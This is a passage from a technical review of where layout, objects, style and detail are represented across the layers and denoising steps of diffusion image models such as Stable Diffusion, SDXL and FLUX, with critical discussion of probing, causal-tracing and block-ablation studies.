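In all three U-Nets, accuracy was far higher at the second enlarging stage than at the bottleneck. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, it then fell sharply one stage closer to the output. Principal-component maps of that model similarly showed coarse regions at the bottleneck, clear objects at the second enlarging stage and lower-level patterns after it.

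The pattern depended on what the classifier had to recognise. On Caltech-101, whose classes include elephants and sailing ships, the bottleneck of Stable Diffusion 1.5 performed almost as well as the second enlarging stage, and a moderate amount of noise worked better than almost none. Telling two breeds of terrier apart takes finer detail than recognising an elephant, which has a distinctive outline.

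Kim and colleagues also trained sparse autoencoders on the activations and checked whether the pictures that activated each feature most strongly came from a single class. By this measure, the bottleneck was by far the best source for Caltech-101, while the classifier did slightly better with the second enlarging stage. The classifier result deserves more weight, because the other measure takes the standard deviation of class numbers, which are arbitrary, so a mix of classes 3 and 4 counts as purer than one of classes 3 and 90.

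An image at noise level 25 out of 1,000 is almost a clean photograph, so these accuracies don't show when a dog's breed is settled during generation. Results from one model may also not hold for another. The two versions of Stable Diffusion have similar U-Nets but different text encoders and training data, and their accuracies at the bottleneck differ by 13 points.

### Predicting quality a fifth of the way through

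If early activations already contain the layout, they may also indicate how good the finished picture will be. Guo, Wei and Jing (2026), in *Toward Early Quality Assessment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, tested this on Stable Diffusion 2, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and Large, and FLUX.1-dev. For each model, they generated five pictures for each of 100,000 captions and scored them with eight automatic evaluators. For each evaluator, they then trained a small network to rank the pictures using one block's activations from partway through the run. This network has attention and convolutional layers, so it can do far more computation of its own than a linear probe.

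They measured success by Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree exactly. After 20% of the steps, the correlation with ImageReward, an evaluator trained on human preferences, was 0.99 on all four models. For CLIPScore it was between 0.71 and 0.79, and for a score of visual appeal between 0.65 and 0.70. After only 10% of the steps, the correlation with ImageReward was between 0.70 and 0.78. Waiting until 30% of the steps brought almost no improvement over 20%.

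The predictor for ImageReward also receives the prompt's encoding, and some captions are difficult regardless of the starting noise, so part of its 0.99 correlation may come from recognising hard captions.

A more practical test avoids this by choosing among five runs for the same caption. Guo and colleagues stopped all five runs 20% of the way through, finished only the most promising one, and compared its score with the average of five finished pictures. The average ImageReward score rose from 0.49 to 1.59 on Stable Diffusion 2 and from 0.92 to 1.79 on FLUX.1-dev. This took $0.2 + 0.8 \times \tfrac{1}{5} = 0.36$ of the denoising needed to finish all five.

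The size of the gain is in doubt because another experiment in the same paper gives a different result. On 1,000 captions with FLUX.1-dev, choosing the best of 10 runs gave a score of about 1.36, and the best of 100 gave about 1.45. Choosing from more runs should not lower the best score. Both experiments show a clear improvement over the unselected average, which was about 0.95 in the second, so the activations do seem to contain some information about quality.

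Guo and colleagues think the useful signal is layout. Their principal-component maps show stable object shapes from about 20% of the way through the run, in the third enlarging block of Stable Diffusion 2 and in middle-to-deep blocks of the newer models. They suggest that ImageReward is easier to predict than CLIPScore because it depends on composition, while CLIPScore depends on fine texture. That is doubtful, since CLIP is not very sensitive to texture. They also suggest, more plausibly, that CLIPScore gives many pictures nearly the same score, which makes their order hard to predict. Yu and Lu's curves suggest that a preview of the picture may also contain much of this information by 20%, but Guo and colleagues' main results do not compare the probe with scoring the preview.

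### Why accuracy rises and then falls with depth

Probe accuracy usually rises with depth to a peak somewhere inside the network, then falls. This happens in both U-Nets and diffusion transformers. The changing grid size could explain it in a U-Net, but a diffusion transformer keeps the same grid size throughout.

In *LayerSync*, Haghighi, van Delft and colleagues (2025) found that accuracy at classification and segmentation rose with depth and peaked before the last blocks of SiT-XL/2, a 28-block transformer trained on ImageNet. The blocks also fell into three groups, with similar activations within each, which they describe as handling local detail, then global content, then the conversion back to a latent. Others describe the same curve as a passage from coarse to fine, with accuracy peaking at whatever level of detail suits the test. The two descriptions disagree about whether the shallow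 blocks handle local detail or coarse structure, but both attribute the drop after the peak to a change in what the activations represent.

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *We Have Been Interpreting Diffusion Transformer Backbone Behaviors Wrong*, argue that the curve depends on what the network has to output. They divide the depth of a diffusion transformer into three phases:

1. In the preparation phase, the shallow blocks extract traces of the clean latent and the noise from the input and store them in the residual stream.
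2. In the rising phase, the next blocks build an abstract description of the picture, which is what a probe for objects or parts picks up.
3. In the descent phase, the deepest blocks combine that description with the stored traces to form the prediction.

On this account the description survives to the end. It becomes harder to read because the network writes its prediction into the same stream.

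To test the idea, Meng and colleagues trained their own models for 200,000 steps on ImageNet, using an architecture derived from DiT and SiT. They kept the architecture fixed and varied the training target, which they defined as

$$a(\theta) = \cos\theta\;\epsilon - \sin\theta\; x_0$$

At 0° the network predicts noise, at 90° the clean latent with its sign reversed, and at 45° the usual velocity $\epsilon - x_0$ divided by $\sqrt2$. Their main probe was DIFT's matching test on SPair-71k.

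In the 45° model, they zeroed some of the updates to the residual stream. Each block makes one update from its attention layer and another from its feed-forward layer, a small network that processes each position separately.

| Updates set to zero | Prediction loss | Matching accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3852 | Baseline |
| Attention, preparation phase | 0.3863 | – |
| Feed-forward, preparation phase | 0.4176 | Better |
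| Feed-forward, same number of blocks in the rising phase | 0.4255 | Worse |

In the third row, without the feed-forward updates of the preparation phase, the network predicts its target less well, but its activations match parts between pictures better. So those updates contribute something to the output that the abstract description does not need. Meng and colleagues conclude that the descent phase uses this contribution. Their conclusion is reasonable but indirect, since they reached it by ruling out the rising phase. Cutting off the deepest blocks' access to the stored traces, while changing nothing else, would test it directly.

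Meng and colleagues have separate evidence about the decline in matching accuracy. When they added one trainable convolutional layer to the matching test, accuracy improved most in the deepest blocks. Whitening, which rescales the activations so that every direction varies equally, had a similar effect. Much of the information about objects must therefore still be present in those blocks. Some of it may also have become finer, and they accept that both explanations could be true.

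Meng and colleagues also predict that a mixed target should need a longer preparation phase than a pure one, because the network must keep track of both noise and picture. The curves broadly matched this prediction, with one exception they cannot explain. When the loss weighted noisy and clean inputs equally, the model that predicted the clean latent no longer showed its usual curve, while the model that predicted noise still did.

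A practical test went better. REPA is a training method that pushes the activations of a chosen block towards those of DINOv2, a vision model. Meng and colleagues found that the preparation phase shortened during training, so they moved the target from block 13 to block 9 as training went on. This gave an FID (an image quality measure where lower is better) of 11.43, compared with 12.33 when they reversed the schedule.

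Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Factors of Pixel-Space Diffusion*, also divide diffusion transformers into three stages, but from different measurements. One of these asks how much of an activation's variation comes from noise:

$$\rho = \frac{N}{N+S}$$

$N$ is the average change in the activations when the noise changes but the picture stays the same, and $S$ is the change when the picture changes but the noise stays the same. In experiments on SiT and JiT (a pixel-based transformer that predicts the clean image), noise became less important through the shallow blocks. The deeper blocks then spread information about the picture over many more directions, which the final layer could combine in a weighted sum to compute its output.

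In both accounts, the deepest blocks prepare the output. SiT's target contains noise, so Meng and colleagues' account suggests that noise should become prominent again in the descent phase, but Ning and colleagues report that it stays low. Perhaps the network keeps the noise in a few directions that add little to the total variation, but neither group tested this. Neither group studied a large text-to-image model, and Meng and colleagues explicitly note a gap between their models and FLUX or Qwen-Image.

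### A few very large activations

In diffusion transformers, a few unusually large entries in each activation vector can also spoil comparisons. *Awakening Diffusion Transformers* (Gan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports entries far larger than the rest in Stable Diffusion 3, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and FLUX. They are the same entries at every image position. In Stable Diffusion 3, for example, entry 810 is one of them.

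Suppose the vector for a position on a dog is $(1, 0)$ and the vector for a position on the grass is $(0, 1)$. Their cosine similarity is 0, so they are easy to tell apart. Now add a third entry of 10 to both:

$$\frac{(1,0,10)\cdot(0,1,10)}{\sqrt{101}\,\sqrt{101}} = \frac{100}{101} \approx 0.99$$

Cosine matching now scores the dog and the grass as almost identical because it includes the large third entry, although the two entries that distinguish them have not changed. A linear probe can still separate them by giving the third entry a weight of zero. Principal component analysis subtracts the average first, which removes the third entry if it is constant, but if it varies from place to place it can still dominate the map.

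In *Revelio*, principal-component maps of DiT showed blended colours without clear objects, and Kim and colleagues concluded that its activations contain less spatial information than those of Stable Diffusion 1.5. But the very large entries that Gan and colleagues found throughout DiT's layers could have hidden the objects in these maps. The breed classifier did equally well on both models, so DiT's activations at least contained information about identity.

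The large entries could also affect the depth curve, since Meng and colleagues' basic test uses cosine distance on raw activations. Whitening should reduce the problem. But they found that whitening also changed the apparent length of the preparation phase, so they instead measured the phase by how cleanly they could separate the traces of picture and noise.

Deleting the entries is a poor solution because the network uses them. When Gan and colleagues disrupted them during generation, the pictures lost fine texture and small details but kept their objects and layout. Disrupting the same number of ordinary entries had little effect. The comparison is somewhat unfair, since changing a very large value is likely to be a bigger disturbance than changing a small one, but even the bigger disturbance didn't change the layout.

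The size of the entries depends mainly on the noise level and hardly at all on the prompt. It follows a set of scaling factors, $\alpha_k$, by which the network multiplies each block's update before adding it to the residual stream. Each block also rescales its input in a way that depends on the noise level:

$$\hat z_k = (1+\gamma_k)\,\operatorname{LayerNorm}(z_k) + \beta_k$$

Gan and colleagues use this built-in rescaling to shrink the large entries before comparing positions. They then add back normalised maps of those entries, because their pattern across the picture is also informative. In their tests, the adjusted activations worked better for both matching and segmentation, without further training of the network.

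## Which U-Net blocks carry layout, objects and style

A U-Net's blocks work on grids of different sizes, so they may control different aspects of the picture. In Stable Diffusion 1.4, the prompt enters through 16 cross-attention layers. One, at the bottleneck, works on an 8 by 8 grid. The 16 by 16, 32 by 32 and 64 by 64 grids have five each, two in the shrinking half of the U-Net and three in the enlarging half. All 16 layers normally receive the same prompt, but a researcher can give them different prompts and see which prompt each part of the picture matches.

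### Different prompts for different layers

*P+* (Voynov, Chu and colleagues, 2023) gave different prompts to different layers of Stable Diffusion. When the low-resolution layers received "green lizard" and the high-resolution layers received "red cube", the model drew a red lizard. Swapping the prompts produced a green cube. In both images, the object came from the prompt given to the low-resolution layers and the colour from the prompt given to the high-resolution layers.

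For a larger test on version 1.4, they made 64 pairs of prompts such as "blue car, impressionism" and "red house, graffiti". Every layer started with one prompt. They then switched the bottleneck layer to the other prompt, followed by more and more of the layers around it, until all 16 had switched. At each stage they generated eight pictures per pair and used CLIP to measure which prompt's object, colour and style the pictures matched. Switching the low-resolution layers was enough to change the object. Style required more layers than the object but fewer than colour, which changed fully only when every layer had the new prompt.

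The layers always received the new word in the same order, with the highest resolution last. Colour may therefore depend on the high-resolution layers in particular, or only on how many layers receive the new word. The red lizard doesn't settle this, because ten of the 16 layers had the word "red" if 32 by 32 and above counts as high resolution, as it does elsewhere in the paper. Giving the new word to the outermost layers first and working inwards would separate the two explanations.

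The attention weights give some support to the idea that a layer's resolution affects what it carries. Across 2,000 prompts that paired an object with an adjective, the low-resolution layers gave relatively more weight to the object and the high-resolution layers relatively more to the adjective.

### Layers and steps together

Agarwal, Karanam and colleagues (2023), in *An Image is Worth Multiple Words*, varied the prompt by denoising step as well. They divided Stable Diffusion's 16 layers into three groups and the run into four stages, and gave each combination its own prompt. In one run the prompts were as follows:

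| Layers | First 20% of the run | 20–40% | 40–80% | Last 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five at 64 by 64 | Blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti | Blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti | Blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti | Blue, lizard, sitting, graffiti |
| Five at 32 by 32, two at 16 by 16 | Red, lizard, sitting, oil painting | Red, lizard, sitting, oil painting | White, lizard, sitting, graffiti | White, lizard, sitting, graffiti |
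| Three at 16 by 16, one at 8 by 8 | Green, cow, standing | Green, cat, sitting | Green, cat, sitting | Green, cow, sitting |

The result was an oil painting of a standing red cat. "Standing" appears only in the low-resolution layers during the first 20% of the run, and "cat" appears only in the same layers from 20 to 80%. "Red" and "oil painting" appear only in the middle group during the first 40%. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that the model takes up layout, object, colour and style at these layers and steps, and that the 64 by 64 layers and the last 20% of the run affect none of them.

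This design is efficient, but the evidence is only a handful of such pictures, with no success rate over many prompts. "Layout" here means an animal's posture, or whether a ball is on or under a table. The middle group also has seven layers, compared with five and four in the others, so "red" had the advantage of more layers than "blue" or "green".

Agarwal and colleagues then built a method, MATTE, that learns separate tokens for the colour, object, style and layout of a reference picture and uses each token only in its assigned layers and steps. When they combined a colour from the reference with a new style, MATTE had a CLIP score of 0.26, against 0.20 for P+ and 0.19 for ProSpect, which varies the prompt only by step. In a survey, 24 people chose MATTE's pictures 74.6% of the time. But MATTE's training includes extra terms that keep the tokens distinct, and these raised the match for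 colour from 0.62 to 0.71 on another measure, so its success can't be credited to the assignments alone.

The two papers disagree about the 64 by 64 layers. In P+, the colour finished changing only when those layers received the new prompt, while Agarwal and colleagues found that those layers had no effect. The measurements may explain part of the difference. P+ used CLIP similarity, which can register a slight shift in colour, while Agarwal and colleagues only looked at whether the cat was red. The 64 by 64 layers may adjust a colour that other layers have set.

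### Causal tracing

Another approach damages the prompt and looks for a layer that can repair the picture. Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, did this with Stable Diffusion in three runs:

1. Generate a picture normally and save the activations.
2. Add random noise to the embedding of the key word, such as "Van Gogh", and generate the picture again.
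3. Repeat the damaged run, but at every denoising step replace one layer's activations with the saved ones.

A layer counted as causal for an attribute if the third picture matched the original caption well enough by CLIP score. The tests covered 70 U-Net layers, including self-attention and convolutional layers, and used 168 captions for objects, 560 for style, 560 for colour and a further set for actions.

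Causal layers were found throughout the U-Net, most densely in the upsampling half. The shallowest self-attention layer could restore style but not objects, colours or actions. Most cross-attention layers could not restore anything, but the one at the bottleneck could restore actions.

Restoring a layer can bring back an attribute that the layer did not create. After the first few steps, the latent in the normal run already contains something like a Van Gogh, and the activations of every layer reflect it. Copying one layer's activations therefore also copies information from other layers and earlier steps. When Basu and colleagues added noise to the entire text encoding, restoring certain single layers still brought back something close to the original picture. This may also explain why the enlarging half had more causal layers, since its activations are closer to the network's final prediction.

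In the CLIP text encoder, only one layer could repair the picture. It was the first self-attention layer, at the last token of the key word. The team tested this layer by editing its output matrix $W$. For each phrase they wanted to change, they took the input $k_i$ that the matrix normally receives and the output $v_i$ that it gives for a replacement phrase, and minimised

$$\sum_i \|Wk_i - v_i\|^2 + \lambda\|W - W'\|^2$$

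Here $W'$ is the original matrix, and $\lambda$ limits how far the new matrix can differ from it. Mapping "Van Gogh" to "painting" removed the artist's style. An edit about the US president raised the pictures' CLIP match with Joe Biden from 0.22 to 0.29 and lowered the match with Donald Trump from 0.28 to 0.23. The same kind of edit in the other self-attention layers did not work.

This layer gives good control over what a word produces, but the model does not necessarily store its knowledge of Van Gogh there. The result may only show where information passes from the word to other tokens. In deeper layers, other tokens have already taken information from the damaged word, so repairing a single token comes too late.

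### Removing an attribute from a few layers

Causal tracing did not generalize to newer models. In *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024) found no single causal layer in the text encoders of Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) or DeepFloyd. About 5% of the layers in SDXL's U-Net were causal, and DeepFloyd's U-Net had no strongly causal layer. They suggest that the single causal layer appears only when a model uses one CLIP encoder on its own.

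They therefore tried to remove attributes instead, giving a few adjacent cross-attention layers a prompt without the attribute, such as "in the style of painting", and the other layers the original prompt with the artist's name. They slid this window of layers along the network to find the position that most reduced the image's CLIP match with the original prompt.

| Model | Cross-attention layers | Window for objects starts at | Window for style starts at |
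|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 16 | Layer 6 | Layer 8 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 16 | Layer 8 | Layer 8 |
| SDXL | 70 | Layer 15 | Layer 45 |

Two layers were enough in Stable Diffusion 1.5, while SDXL needed three for style and five for objects. In DeepFloyd, the position depended on the prompt. It was layer 6 for prompts about the British monarch and layer 12 for prompts about the US president.

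Cross-attention layers looked unimportant in the 2023 experiments but decisive in these. The earlier experiments restored a layer to test whether it was enough by itself, while these removed the attribute to test whether the layers were needed. If a style depends on two layers working together, restoring only one of them will not bring it back.

The result for version 1.5 also conflicts with Agarwal and colleagues' result. Layers 8 and 9, counting from the input, work at 16 by 16 resolution and belong to the group that had no effect on style in their runs. Removing an artist's name may be easier than replacing one style with another, because the word "painting" implies little style of its own.

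### Editing the bottleneck

Kwon and colleagues (2022) treat the activations of the U-Net's bottleneck over all denoising steps as a semantic space, called h-space. Adding a suitable difference vector to these activations can add a smile to a face. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* (2023) builds on this work.

Kwon and colleagues made their edits with an unusual sampling step, known as Asyrp. An ordinary step of the DDIM sampler combines the predicted clean image with some of the predicted noise. Asyrp uses the edited bottleneck activation, $h_t + \Delta h_t$, for the clean image and the original one for the noise:

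$$x_{t-1} = \alpha_{t-1}\,\hat x_0(h_t + \Delta h_t) + \sigma_{t-1}\,\hat\epsilon(h_t)$$

Suppose the edit changes the network's noise prediction by $\delta$, and the ratio $\sigma/\alpha$ falls from 1.0 to 0.9 during the step. The first term then changes by $-1.0\,\alpha_{t-1}\delta$. In an ordinary step, the second term would also change, by $+0.9\,\alpha_{t-1}\delta$, leaving a net change of only $-0.1\,\alpha_{t-1}\delta$. Applying the edit to the first term alone makes the net change ten times as large.

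*Unsupervised Discovery of Interpretable Directions in h-space of Pre-trained Diffusion Models* (2023) says the method applies this step only during an "editing interval", the part of the run in which the model forms high-level content. *Discovering Interpretable Directions in the Semantic Latent Space of Diffusion Models* reports that the asymmetry makes edits stronger, but that they also work without it, using the ordinary sampler.

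These edits show that the bottleneck can influence the content of a picture. It may also carry style. In *Through Van Gogh's Eyes* (2026), bottleneck activations from a latent diffusion model formed separate clusters for different artists, and the clusters stayed separate as noise increased. But artists also differ in what they paint, so the clusters could reflect subjects, such as sunflowers and water lilies, rather than brushwork. Comparing paintings of the same subjects by different artists would test this.

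### A layout block and a style block in SDXL

SDXL groups its 70 cross-attention layers into 11 transformer blocks: four in the shrinking half, one at the bottleneck and six in the enlarging half. In *InstantStyle*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) used these blocks to copy the style of a reference picture without its objects. They used IP-Adapter, an add-on that feeds an encoded picture into the cross-attention layers alongside the prompt. They found that the 4th block corresponds to layout and the 6th to style. Feeding the reference into the 6th block alone was usually enough, and the 4th mattered only when the layout was part of the style.

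This agrees quite well with the window test. SDXL's low-resolution blocks have ten cross-attention layers each, and its other blocks have two. The 4th block therefore starts at layer 15 and the 7th at layer 45, counting in the order the picture passes through them. Surkov and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, a distilled version of SDXL, and their results also suggest that different blocks handle composition and style.

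In *Implicit Style-Content Separation Using B-LoRA*, Frenkel and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned just two of SDXL's blocks on an input picture, instead of feeding the picture into them. They used LoRA, which keeps each weight matrix $W$ frozen and adds a small trainable update $BA$, where $B$ and $A$ are narrow matrices. After training, the updates to one block hold the picture's content and the updates to the other hold its style, so users can combine the content of one picture with the style of another.

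Frenkel and colleagues got this separation when they trained the two updates together, but not when they trained each alone. A block trained alone has to reproduce the whole picture, so it probably learns some of both jobs. If so, each block is better suited to one job but can do part of the other, and calling one "the style block" doesn't mean it can only learn style.

The division is also less tidy for complicated pictures. *UnZipLoRA* (Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a single block is not enough for pictures with fine detail, so it adds another block for content and uses a whole group of blocks in the enlarging half for style.

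### Scheduling style by layer and step

If blocks and steps have different roles, it should help to vary how strongly a method injects style into each. Kulkarni (2026), in *Scheduled Style Injection*, tested this with StyleID, a method that redraws a content picture in the style of another picture. Like Prompt-to-Prompt, StyleID borrows parts of the attention calculation from other runs. In six self-attention layers of the U-Net's enlarging half, it takes the keys and values from the style picture and blends the queries:

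$$\tilde Q = \gamma\, Q_{\text{content}} + (1-\gamma)\, Q_{\text{stylised}}$$

A higher $\gamma$ preserves more of the content picture and transfers less style. StyleID normally uses 0.75 at every layer and step. Kulkarni decreased $\gamma$ from 0.75 to 0.375, or increased it from 0.375 to 0.75, either across the six layers from shallowest to deepest or across the 50 steps from first to last.

Each setting produced 800 pictures with Stable Diffusion 1.4. FID measures how far the results are from the style pictures, and LPIPS how far they are from the content pictures. ArtFID combines them as $(1+\text{FID})(1+\text{LPIPS})$. Lower is better for all three.

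| Setting of $\gamma$ | ArtFID | FID (style) | LPIPS (content) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.75 | 28.806 | 18.135 | 0.505 |
| Fixed at 0.50 | 27.430 | 16.572 | 0.561 |
| Falling across layers | 27.471 | 16.506 | 0.569 |
| Rising across layers | 28.249 | 17.546 | 0.523 |
| Falling across steps | 27.089 | 16.250 | 0.570 |
| Rising across steps | 28.530 | 17.735 | 0.523 |

Falling schedules had better ArtFID scores than rising ones, and the order was the same on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 2.1. Kulkarni explains this by the need to protect structure in the shallow layers and early steps. The LPIPS scores do not fit that explanation well, because the falling schedules preserved less of the content picture than the rising ones at the same average $\gamma$. A simpler explanation is that strong style injection in the deeper layers and late steps changes the finished picture more and preserves less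 of its content.

The gain over a fixed setting is also small. The schedule that falls across layers scored slightly worse than a fixed 0.50 on ArtFID and LPIPS, although the paper says it preserves content better. The schedule that falls across steps improved ArtFID, and a curved version lowered it to 26.976. But most of the effect is movement along the existing trade-off between FID and LPIPS. A straight line through the two fixed settings, extended to an LPIPS of 0.570, gives an FID of about 16.32, close to the 16.25 that Kulkarni measured.

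Adding a depth map of the content picture gave a clearer improvement. One such combination reached an FID of 16.520 and an LPIPS of 0.553, both better than with the fixed 0.50. But the depth map supplies extra information about the content, so this result is weak evidence of what the blocks do.

### Information that goes around an edited block

Skip connections are the main weakness of all these experiments. In each stage of the enlarging half, the first convolution combines the activations $h$ that have come up from the bottleneck with the activations $s$ from a skip connection, roughly as

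$$y = W_h h + W_s s$$

An edit at the bottleneck changes $h$ but not $s$ during that step. If a researcher erases a cat from the bottleneck and the cat still appears, the bottleneck may play no part in drawing the cat, or it may normally help while the skip connections carry enough information to draw the cat without it. The result fits both explanations, so it does not show that the bottleneck plays no part.

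Information can bypass an edited layer through the latent. If a cat has begun to form by step 10, that information is available to every block through the latent at step 11, even if the researcher changes the text in one layer. The prompt also enters Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 16 places, so changing it at one leaves the other 15 unchanged.

The window test could miss such backups, because it changes only adjacent layers together. With 16 layers and a window of two, it covers 15 of the 120 possible pairs. If one layer before the bottleneck and another well after it could each supply the style, changing either alone would have little effect, and no window would include both.

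Researchers could test whether the bottleneck and the skip connections can each make up for the loss of the other by changing each alone and then both together. If the cat disappears only when both are changed, either path can compensate for the other. However, the effects of large changes to both can be hard to interpret. Kulkarni notes that DiffStyle, which transfers style by manipulating the bottleneck and the skip connections, found that simply inserting features made the content collapse. Such a collapse may reflect damage to the network rather than the loss of one kind of information.

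### Which results depend on resolution

P+ and the study by Agarwal and colleagues both grouped layers mainly by grid size. In a U-Net, the low-resolution layers are also in the middle of the network, so neither study can separate the effect of grid size from that of depth. Grid size probably matters, because each position in an 8 by 8 grid covers 64 by 64 pixels of the finished picture, which is better suited to controlling what occupies a region than to controlling brushstrokes. Kulkarni's six layers work at 32 by 32 and 64 by 64, so that layer schedule can't separate the two effects either.

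A diffusion transformer uses a single grid size, so it has no low-resolution layers in which to place the word "lizard" and no bottleneck like the U-Net's. Neither the P+ rule nor h-space therefore has a direct counterpart there. This reasoning doesn't apply to the causal layer in the text encoder, which depends on the encoder rather than the denoising network's grid.

SDXL is the best evidence that resolution is not the whole explanation. Its 4th and 6th blocks are on either side of the bottleneck, but both work on a 32 by 32 grid for a 1,024 by 1,024 pixel picture. The difference between the layout block and the style block must come from something else, such as their position in the network or what they learned in training. A network with constant resolution could develop a similar division, but we can't tell from SDXL which of that network's blocks would carry layout and which would carry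 style.

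## Which diffusion-transformer blocks carry meaning and detail

All the blocks in a diffusion transformer work on the same grid, so its shape doesn't show what each block does. To find out, researchers have disturbed individual blocks and looked at how the picture changes. Most of this work uses FLUX.1-dev, which has 57 blocks, numbered from 0 to 56 in the papers. The first 19 are double-stream and the other 38 are single-stream.

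### Skipping, blanking and doubling

Each block of an MMDiT adds one update to the text stream $c$ and another to the image stream $x$:

$$c' = c + R_c(c, x), \qquad x' = x + R_x(c, x)$$

In *TexTailor*, Li and colleagues altered this calculation in three ways, one block at a time. The table assumes that the altered text passes to the next block, as their description implies.

| Test | Text the next block receives | Image the next block receives |
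|---|---|---|
| Skip the block | $c$ | $x$ |
| Blank its text input | $R_c(0, x)$ | $x + R_x(0, x)$ |
| Double its text input | $2c + R_c(2c, x)$ | $x + R_x(2c, x)$ |

They used 633 prompts about colour, shape and spatial relations, with five fixed seeds. For every prompt and seed, they generated one ordinary picture and one picture per block for each test. On FLUX.1-dev that makes 172 pictures per prompt and seed, or about 544,000 in all. They did the same with Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, which has 38 blocks, and Qwen-Image, which has 60. They used a vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, to answer yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as whether the chair was above the ice cream cone. They measured how much each test picture differed from the ordinary one with CLIP and DINOv2.

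Skipping a block did the most harm in blocks 0 to 5 and in the deepest blocks. Most middle blocks mattered little, but block 18 of FLUX.1-dev was a clear exception. Li and colleagues suggest that it matters because it lies on the boundary between the double-stream and single-stream parts. They also found that block 35 of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large was sensitive. That model has only double-stream blocks, so such a boundary can't explain the result.

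Blanking the text did more harm than skipping the block, especially in roughly the first 20 blocks. Blanking it in the deepest blocks hardly lowered the CLIP score. The paper therefore attributes meaning to the shallower blocks and fine detail to the deeper ones. Qwen-Image was more robust, and only its first and last few blocks were sensitive.

Doubling the text improved all three attributes in some of the shallower blocks, though less so in Qwen-Image. Li and colleagues built on this with a method that multiplies the text by 1.5 in a few evenly spaced blocks, such as 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 in FLUX.1-dev. The table shows scores on T2I-CompBench, a standard test of whether pictures match detailed prompts.

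| Model and blocks amplified | Colour | Shape | Spatial relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, none | 0.728 | 0.559 | 0.287 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, four chosen | 0.805 | 0.674 | 0.365 |
| FLUX.1-dev, none | 0.732 | 0.491 | 0.294 |
| FLUX.1-dev, five chosen | 0.780 | 0.548 | 0.328 |
| FLUX.1-dev, five random | 0.762 | 0.507 | 0.312 |
| FLUX.1-dev, all 57 | 0.236 | 0.274 | 0.050 |
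| Qwen-Image, none | 0.855 | 0.636 | 0.397 |
| Qwen-Image, five chosen | 0.868 | 0.635 | 0.456 |

The method clearly works on the first two models. But amplifying the text in five random blocks gave 63% of the improvement in colour, 53% in spatial relations and 29% in shape. Much of the benefit therefore comes from amplifying the text at all, and the rest comes from the choice of blocks.

### What blanking and doubling do to the text

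These two tests do something different from what their names suggest, because a block normalises its input before using it. LayerNorm subtracts the average of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation. The lists $(1, 3)$ and $(2, 6)$ both become $(-1, 1)$, so doubling makes practically no difference to what the block calculates:

$$R_c(2c, x) \approx R_c(c, x), \qquad R_x(2c, x) \approx R_x(c, x)$$

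Doubling changes only the block's text output and leaves its image output as it was. The text output becomes $2c + R_c(c, x)$, so the old text counts for twice as much relative to the block's update. Updates from later blocks also count for less. Doubling therefore seems to work by slowing the network's rewriting of the text, and any benefit has to arise in later blocks. This is an inference from the architecture, but an easy test is to double the text in the last block, which should leave the picture unchanged because the network discards that block's text output.

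It would also explain why amplifying all 57 blocks was destructive. If the multiplications accumulate, they enlarge the text about ten billion times by the last block, and the updates can hardly change it.

Blanking has a different problem because it replaces the text stream with an unusual input. After normalisation, a block applies a shift that depends on the noise level but not on the token, so a text stream of zeros becomes hundreds of identical tokens. These may cause as much of the harm as the missing words.

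The words also stay missing for the rest of the denoising step. Blanking the text at block 3 removes the original text from blocks 4 to 56 too, while blanking it at block 50 removes it from only six more. Even if every block used the text equally, blanking would therefore do more harm than skipping, and more harm in shallow blocks than in deep ones. This makes the results weaker evidence for a division between meaning and detail than they seem.

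Qwen-Image's robustness is more informative. It still drew the right things when its text was removed partway through the network, probably because its image tokens had already taken in most of the text's meaning within the first few blocks. This fits the experiments on template tokens.

A cleaner version of the test would blank the text only for the image tokens in one block and pass the original text on to the next block.

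### Vital layers

Avrahami, Patashnik and colleagues (2024), in *Stable Flow*, had already used the skipping test to decide which blocks to use for editing pictures. They generated 64 pictures with FLUX.1-dev, skipped each block in turn, and measured its importance, or "vitality", as

$$\text{vitality}(\ell) = 1 - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} d\big(M_{\text{full}}(i),\, M_{-\ell}(i)\big)$$

Here $k$ is the number of pictures, $M_{\text{full}}(i)$ is the ordinary version of picture $i$, $M_{-\ell}(i)$ is the version without block $\ell$, and $d$ is the similarity between the two versions, measured with DINOv2. They called the blocks above a chosen threshold "vital layers".

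The supplement to the conference version (Avrahami and colleagues, 2025) lists ten blocks in FLUX.1-dev that strongly affect the image when skipped: 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54 and 56. Skipping block 0 left only noise. Skipping block 18 changed the overall structure and the subject's identity, while skipping block 56 changed texture and fine detail. Skipping block 5 or 52, which are not on the list, made little difference. Switching the similarity measure to CLIP or LPIPS kept eight of the ten blocks and replaced 25 and 28 with shallower ones.

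These are averages, and some blocks matter far more for one picture than for another. The spread in similarity across the 64 pictures was 0.146 for block 18, the second largest of any block, and usually around 0.03 for the deepest blocks. Most of the prompts also described a single main object, so a block that helps arrange several objects might not stand out.

To edit a picture, Avrahami and colleagues generate the original and the edited version side by side. In the vital layers, the edited version uses the original's keys and values for its image tokens. They compared this with other choices of blocks on 3,200 edits of photographs, such as adding a hat or raising a hand. They used three CLIP scores, one of which measures whether the picture changed in the same way as the prompt.

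| Blocks that receive the original's keys and values | Match with the new prompt | Similarity to the original | Match between the two changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital layers | 0.23 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
| The same number of other blocks | 0.25 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| All blocks | 0.17 | 0.98 | 0.00 |

Copying activations gives better evidence than skipping blocks, because the copied activations come from an ordinary run of the network. Copying them in the vital layers preserves the original image far better than copying them in the same number of other blocks. Copying them in all the blocks preserves the image so well that the edit fails.

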